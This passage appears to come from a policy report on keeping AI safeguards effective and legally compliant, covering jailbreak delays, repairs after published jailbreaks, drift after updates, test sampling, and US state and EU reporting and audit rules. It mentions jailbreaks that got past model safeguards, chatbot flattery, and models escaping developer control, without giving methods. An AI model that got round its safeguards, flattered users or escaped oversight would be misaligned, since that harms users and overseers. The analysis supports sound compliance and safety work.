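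One objection to a "state of the art" standard is that it ties every company's duty to the budgets of the richest laboratories. The institute's finding that robustness depends mostly on investment strengthens this objection, since a small company can't match years of dedicated work. A "reasonable" standard can more easily take that into account. Small companies can also comply more cheaply by leaving out the feature, which seems a fair demand of a photo app that can't afford to stop users from making fake nude images of people.

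#### Delay

For the most dangerous capabilities, the institute argues that delay alone is valuable because it gives governments and defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period in which to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available. This is a good argument about policy, but it applies poorly to duties that protect individuals, because a fake nude does its victim the same harm even if it took three hours to make.

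Delaying people who try to get round a control still helps such a company comply, because fewer of them succeed. Most teenagers would give up long before an expert would. This fits the recital's phrase "sufficiently reduce", at least until somebody publishes a method that others can follow in a minute. A company that relies on delay therefore has to watch for published methods and respond to them.

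#### Detection and account bans

The EU's ban requires detection among other things, since a provider must correct misuse that it observes. Detection can't replace prevention, because the user may already have saved the picture by then. It is more useful against attacks that take many steps, such as planning a break-in to a company's network, where the provider can intervene before the harm is complete.

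Account bans have the same weakness, as X's warning to Grok users showed, and people can easily evade them by opening a new account. A ban makes sense as a supplement for repeat offenders whose payment details the company holds.

Banning is a poor response when the user is the person at risk. A chatbot that locked out a suicidal teenager for getting round its safeguards could leave the teenager without the referral that state laws require. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine broke its terms by bypassing safeguards. That may affect who is liable, but a company that builds a control for people in crisis should expect some of them to try to get round it.

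#### Fast repair

Fixing a weak control quickly comes closest to counting as compliance, because the EU's ban requires providers to correct known misuse and the court order on song lyrics requires a prompt response to reported failures. But neither rule excuses a control that was weak from the start. Under the EU's wording, a company that released an unprotected image editor could already have broken the ban, even if it fixed the editor within a day.

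A fix also has to cover attacks similar to the one reported. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks that the institute found in GPT-5.6, but the institute still expected similar ones to work. If a company blocks only the exact prompt in each complaint, it may close every complaint on time while its controls remain almost as easy to get round.

When a company repairs its safeguards, someone outside the company should test the repair. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. SecureBio repeated its test on the repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. A regulator would have good reason to trust the second repair more, even if both worked equally well.

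## Keeping controls working through updates and proving it to regulators

A company that has repaired a weak control still has to keep it working while the rest of the product changes. Updates to the model, prompts or data can cause drift, a change in the product's behaviour after testing. Drift can disable a control that nobody has changed, so test results from launch become weaker evidence about the product with each update.

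### How a control that passed at launch can fail later

Paul and Nandy audited an advisory chatbot that searched 84,000 documents for relevant text and passed it to a model, which wrote the answer. The company rebuilt the search index three times in six weeks. The share of false answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% (from 16 to about 35), an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If customers' questions were similar, the chatbot was giving about 470 more false answers a day.

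No index rebuild triggered a review, and the company never updated its documentation. Even once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, they may not force a review in such cases. They require continuous risk management, but a company has to repeat the formal conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". A new index doesn't clearly qualify, because it leaves the model unchanged.

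Staff had also edited the chatbot's prompt template three times in eight weeks. They saved each version, but nobody checked the edits for compliance. Even a small edit can affect compliance. If the seller of the study-help chatbot told the model to keep replies under 50 words, for example, the model might start leaving out the crisis line's number.

A new model can undo trained refusals, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. New tools produce output that the old controls never examine. If the study-help chatbot gained an image generator, for example, a classifier that reads only text would not check the pictures.

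### A maintenance procedure

A company first needs a list of changes that require a retest. Paul and Nandy's framework covers five: a shift in the chatbot's answers over 24 hours, new documents in the search index, edited prompts, changes to fine-tuned parts, and new abilities, which the company tests for monthly. Depending on the change, the company has to repeat its attack tests within 4 hours, add a manual review within 48 hours, or reassess the whole system. Software detects a changed index by comparing a hash of its documents with the hash from the last assessment, and this check caught the first rebuild of the index.

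Their list doesn't name a replacement model or an added tool, and a company should include both.

| Change | What it can break | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Trained refusals, tone, and probes that read the old model's activations | Every acceptance test |
| Edited system prompt | Instructions that the new text contradicts | Tests of every behaviour the prompt controls |
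| Rebuilt search index | Accuracy, and limits on what the chatbot may quote | Fixed factual questions and tests for forbidden text |
| New tool or type of output | Nothing directly, but old controls may not cover it | New tests written for that output |
| New classifier or threshold | The balance between misses and false positives | Harmful and harmless test requests |

The tests should stay the same from one version to the next, because a company that changes its questions can't tell whether a worse result comes from the product or the test. New questions can go in a separate set. Paul and Nandy's full set of checks before release added about 45 minutes for the chatbot, so the company could have run it after every rebuild.

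The next step is a silent trial, in which the new control runs in the background while the old one stays in force, as in the shadow deployment of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Silent trials suit classifiers better than models. Staff can compare a new model's background replies with the old model's, but users respond only to the old model, so the trial can't show how a long conversation with the new one would develop.

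The company can then release the version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Small stages catch common failures but can miss rare ones. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and one in 10,000 involves suicidal thoughts, a 1% stage will include such a conversation about once every ten days. The company therefore has to run scripted crisis tests before the release.

If something goes wrong after an update, staff need to be able to restore the previous version. They should save the model version, prompt, index and classifier settings together, because restoring only one of them may not bring back the old behaviour. A company that rents its model depends on the laboratory to keep the old version available, so it should ask how much notice it will get before the laboratory withdraws that version.

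One named person should own each control and have the authority to stop a release. Otherwise, engineers who rebuild an index may assume that compliance staff are testing it when the compliance staff don't know about the rebuild.

The owner also needs records detailed enough to find the cause of a failure. The advisory chatbot's answers varied partly at random, and the company didn't log the randomness setting used for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the company couldn't tell why from its records.

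### How many answers to check

The advisory chatbot's team read 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%. That is far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence, according to Paul and Nandy's framework. The percentage matters little, because the sample size a company needs depends mainly on what it wants to find out and hardly at all on how many answers its chatbot gives.

Suppose 5% of answers are bad and staff read *n* of them at random:

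*chance of seeing at least one bad answer = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

The chance of noticing that something was wrong is 92% with 50 answers and just over 95% with 59, so the team was close to the usual 95% standard.

Estimating how often answers are bad takes many more:

*answers needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²*

Here *p* is the expected share of bad answers, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. A company that doesn't know the rate should assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, and check 385 answers to get within 5 percentage points. If the true rate is around 5%, that margin is too wide to distinguish an excellent product from one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Getting within one point of a rate near 5% takes about 1,825 answers.

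The drift may have been hard to notice from a single day's answers. If live answers had the same error rates as the 500 test questions, the team would have found an average of 1.6 false answers a day before the rebuilds and 3.6 afterwards, so a day with three could easily belong to either period. Over a week, the averages would have been 11 and 25, and a simple running total would probably have revealed the drift.

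A single example of flattery is enough for a regulator to show that a chatbot has broken New York's ban. A sample of 59 with no violations would be a poor defence, because the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. Compliance with the EU's "reliably prevent" standard for sexual images depends more on how often the safeguards fail. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through, a company would need to test about 3,000 attempts that resemble what real users try, and block all of them.

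Random sampling also works badly for rare situations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves suicidal thoughts, a random sample of 385 has a 96% chance of containing none. To check its crisis protocol, a company needs scripted tests and samples of both the conversations its classifier flagged and those that scored just below the threshold.

### When laws differ from place to place

A company that operates in many places can apply the strictest rule everywhere, offer regional versions, or withdraw from a market. Anthropic's text watermark, for example, meets an EU duty but applies worldwide.

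One rule works well when the laws require similar things. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age-estimation methods as California. State rules on flattery also overlap. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires reasonable measures against praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". A chatbot that satisfies New York's undefined and absolute ban would very probably meet California's standard too.

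The disadvantage is that users everywhere are subject to the strictest law, even where it does harm. New York limits what a chatbot can remember about a minor's mental health. If a company applied that limit nationwide, its chatbot couldn't take extra care with a Californian teenager who had mentioned suicide the day before.

X's block on generating bikini pictures of real people with Grok applied only where such pictures are illegal. Regional versions like this multiply the maintenance work, because every update must be tested separately on each one, and a fix may reach one version but not another.

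In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which users the US export order covered. Withdrawing a product is the surest way to comply, but it also cuts off every lawful user.

The choice should depend on how much the control burdens users. Notices and watermarks inconvenience users so little that one worldwide version makes sense. Restrictions on memory take away something many adults want, so they justify the extra work of a regional version. Withdrawal is easiest to defend for a single feature that the company can't make safe, such as editing photographs of strangers.

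### What companies must show, and to whom

American states have begun to require evidence in two areas. SB 1119 deals with harm to children from companion chatbots. Laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with catastrophic risk from the most powerful models, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These laws cover help with weapons, crimes such as cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control.

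These catastrophic-risk laws apply to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. A fake nude or a missed crisis referral would not normally count as an incident under these laws, so a company can comply with all three while its other controls are failing.

| Law | Evidence required | Who receives it | Time to report an incident | Start |
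|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Risk assessments and audits | Auditors see the documents; the attorney general and the public get audit summaries | Parents, as soon as practicable after a child's serious self-harm | July 2027; first audits due by January 2029 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
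| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public; incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Safety framework, model reports and a yearly audit | The public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
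| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models | The AI Office | Depends on the harm | AI Act duties since August 2025 |

#### Risk assessments under SB 1119

From July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. According to the signed text on GovBuddy, the assessment must summarise test results for each kind of harm and explain the methods. A company that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. This is sensible because a public benchmark can't cover a product's own prompt, search index or crisis card.

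The law defines a substantial modification as any update to a system that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This depends on the update's effect rather than on which part changed, so an index rebuild that doubled a chatbot's false answers could well count. A company can't know whether performance has changed without testing, so it has to run its fixed tests after every update to find out whether the law requires a full assessment.

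The audit rule discourages companies from looking hard for new risks. Audits normally take place every two years, but a company needs an extra one before releasing a modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. A company that finds such a risk may therefore have to delay the release and pay for another audit.

Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need audits until 2032. The seller of the study-help chatbot would probably be exempt until then, but it would still have to write the risk assessments. By January 2028, and every two years after that, it would also have to test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features. These laws contain few other requirements to check that a control is usable.

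#### Frameworks and incident reports

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and respond to incidents. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires them to review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a report, so developers largely set that threshold themselves.

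Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a modest promise less risky for the developer than an ambitious one, as with the pass mark in Paul and Nandy's framework. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety that would correct for this.

New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* suggests this could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Both states require a framework to cover the same ten subjects, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe them "in detail", so a document written to New York's standard should also work in California. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws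 as an emerging national standard in practice.

The deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's 72-hour period can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it finishes investigating. A company that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets every deadline except when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which each state requires the developer to report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

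The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on such models. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter write a framework much like those in the American laws and send the AI Office a report on each of these models.

### Enforcement so far

The best-documented interventions use older powers. They include the court order on Anthropic's lyrics guardrails, the export order on Fable 5, and the British and EU investigations of Grok, which were still undecided in early December.

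Most of the newer laws have produced little evidence yet. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 1119's main duties and Illinois's audits start later. SB 53 has applied for almost a year, but only California's attorney general can seek its penalties. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will use anonymous, combined data, so it may show how many serious failures companies reported without revealing which controls failed.

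New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. For developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, even $3 million is less than 1% of that revenue. The published frameworks may influence these developers more, because customers, journalists and competitors can check a company's conduct against its own promises.

### What audits can and cannot verify

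Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider shift away from relying on companies' own reports. SB 1119 will impose a similar requirement on large chatbot companies.

Auditors can verify fairly well whether a company followed its procedures, such as running tests on the dates it claims, keeping the results and acting on them. Both laws also require auditors to assess whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for its controls and the authority to carry it out. In the index-rebuild case, an auditor with the change log and the test records would have seen that the company rebuilt the index three times without a review.

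Verifying that a product is safe is much harder. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and model reports. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. SB 1119 goes further by requiring the auditor to describe the protections a company adopted and document how it tested them. But neither law expressly requires auditors to test the product themselves, so their conclusions may depend on tests the company designed.

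Audits also become outdated quickly. A chatbot company that rebuilds its search index every week will do so about 104 times between two audits under SB 1119. Illinois's yearly schedule is better, but a developer may still release several models in that time.

Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, but companies can restrict copying and note-taking and require them to work on the company's premises. This protects trade secrets and dangerous information, though an auditor who can't take data away will find it harder to repeat a calculation or have a colleague check it. Companies can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the company still chooses the auditor, who may hope for more work.

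California has tried to address part of this problem in a separate law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), AI auditors will have to register with the state from January 2029 and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from working for that company for a year after the audit. The final version dropped that ban, so an auditor could apparently give a company a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job there.

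The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that Illinois is requiring audits before the profession exists. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the group argues that there is no standard method, no class of qualified auditors and no agreement on what counts as evidence. The timing supports the objection, since Illinois's audits begin a year before California's register has to open. But the objection is weaker for audits of procedure, because accountants and security auditors already check whether companies follow their own rules. They could do much of this work with help from people who understand AI models. Judging whether a safety test is any good requires much scarcer expertise.

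The public will see only part of the results. Illinois requires frontier developers to publish the auditor's report within 30 days and justify any redactions. Parents will learn less about a chatbot's audit under California's SB 1119, which requires the company to publish only a high-level summary. The company sends another summary to the attorney general, who needs a reason to request the full report and must keep it confidential.

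Auditors could learn more by choosing updates at random from the company's change log and asking for the retest that followed each one. If the company had skipped 5% of its retests, checking 59 updates from a long log would give a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped retest. Auditors could also watch the company rerun its fixed tests on the live product and compare the results with those on file. A large difference would mean either that the product's behavior had changed or that the original figures were wrong.
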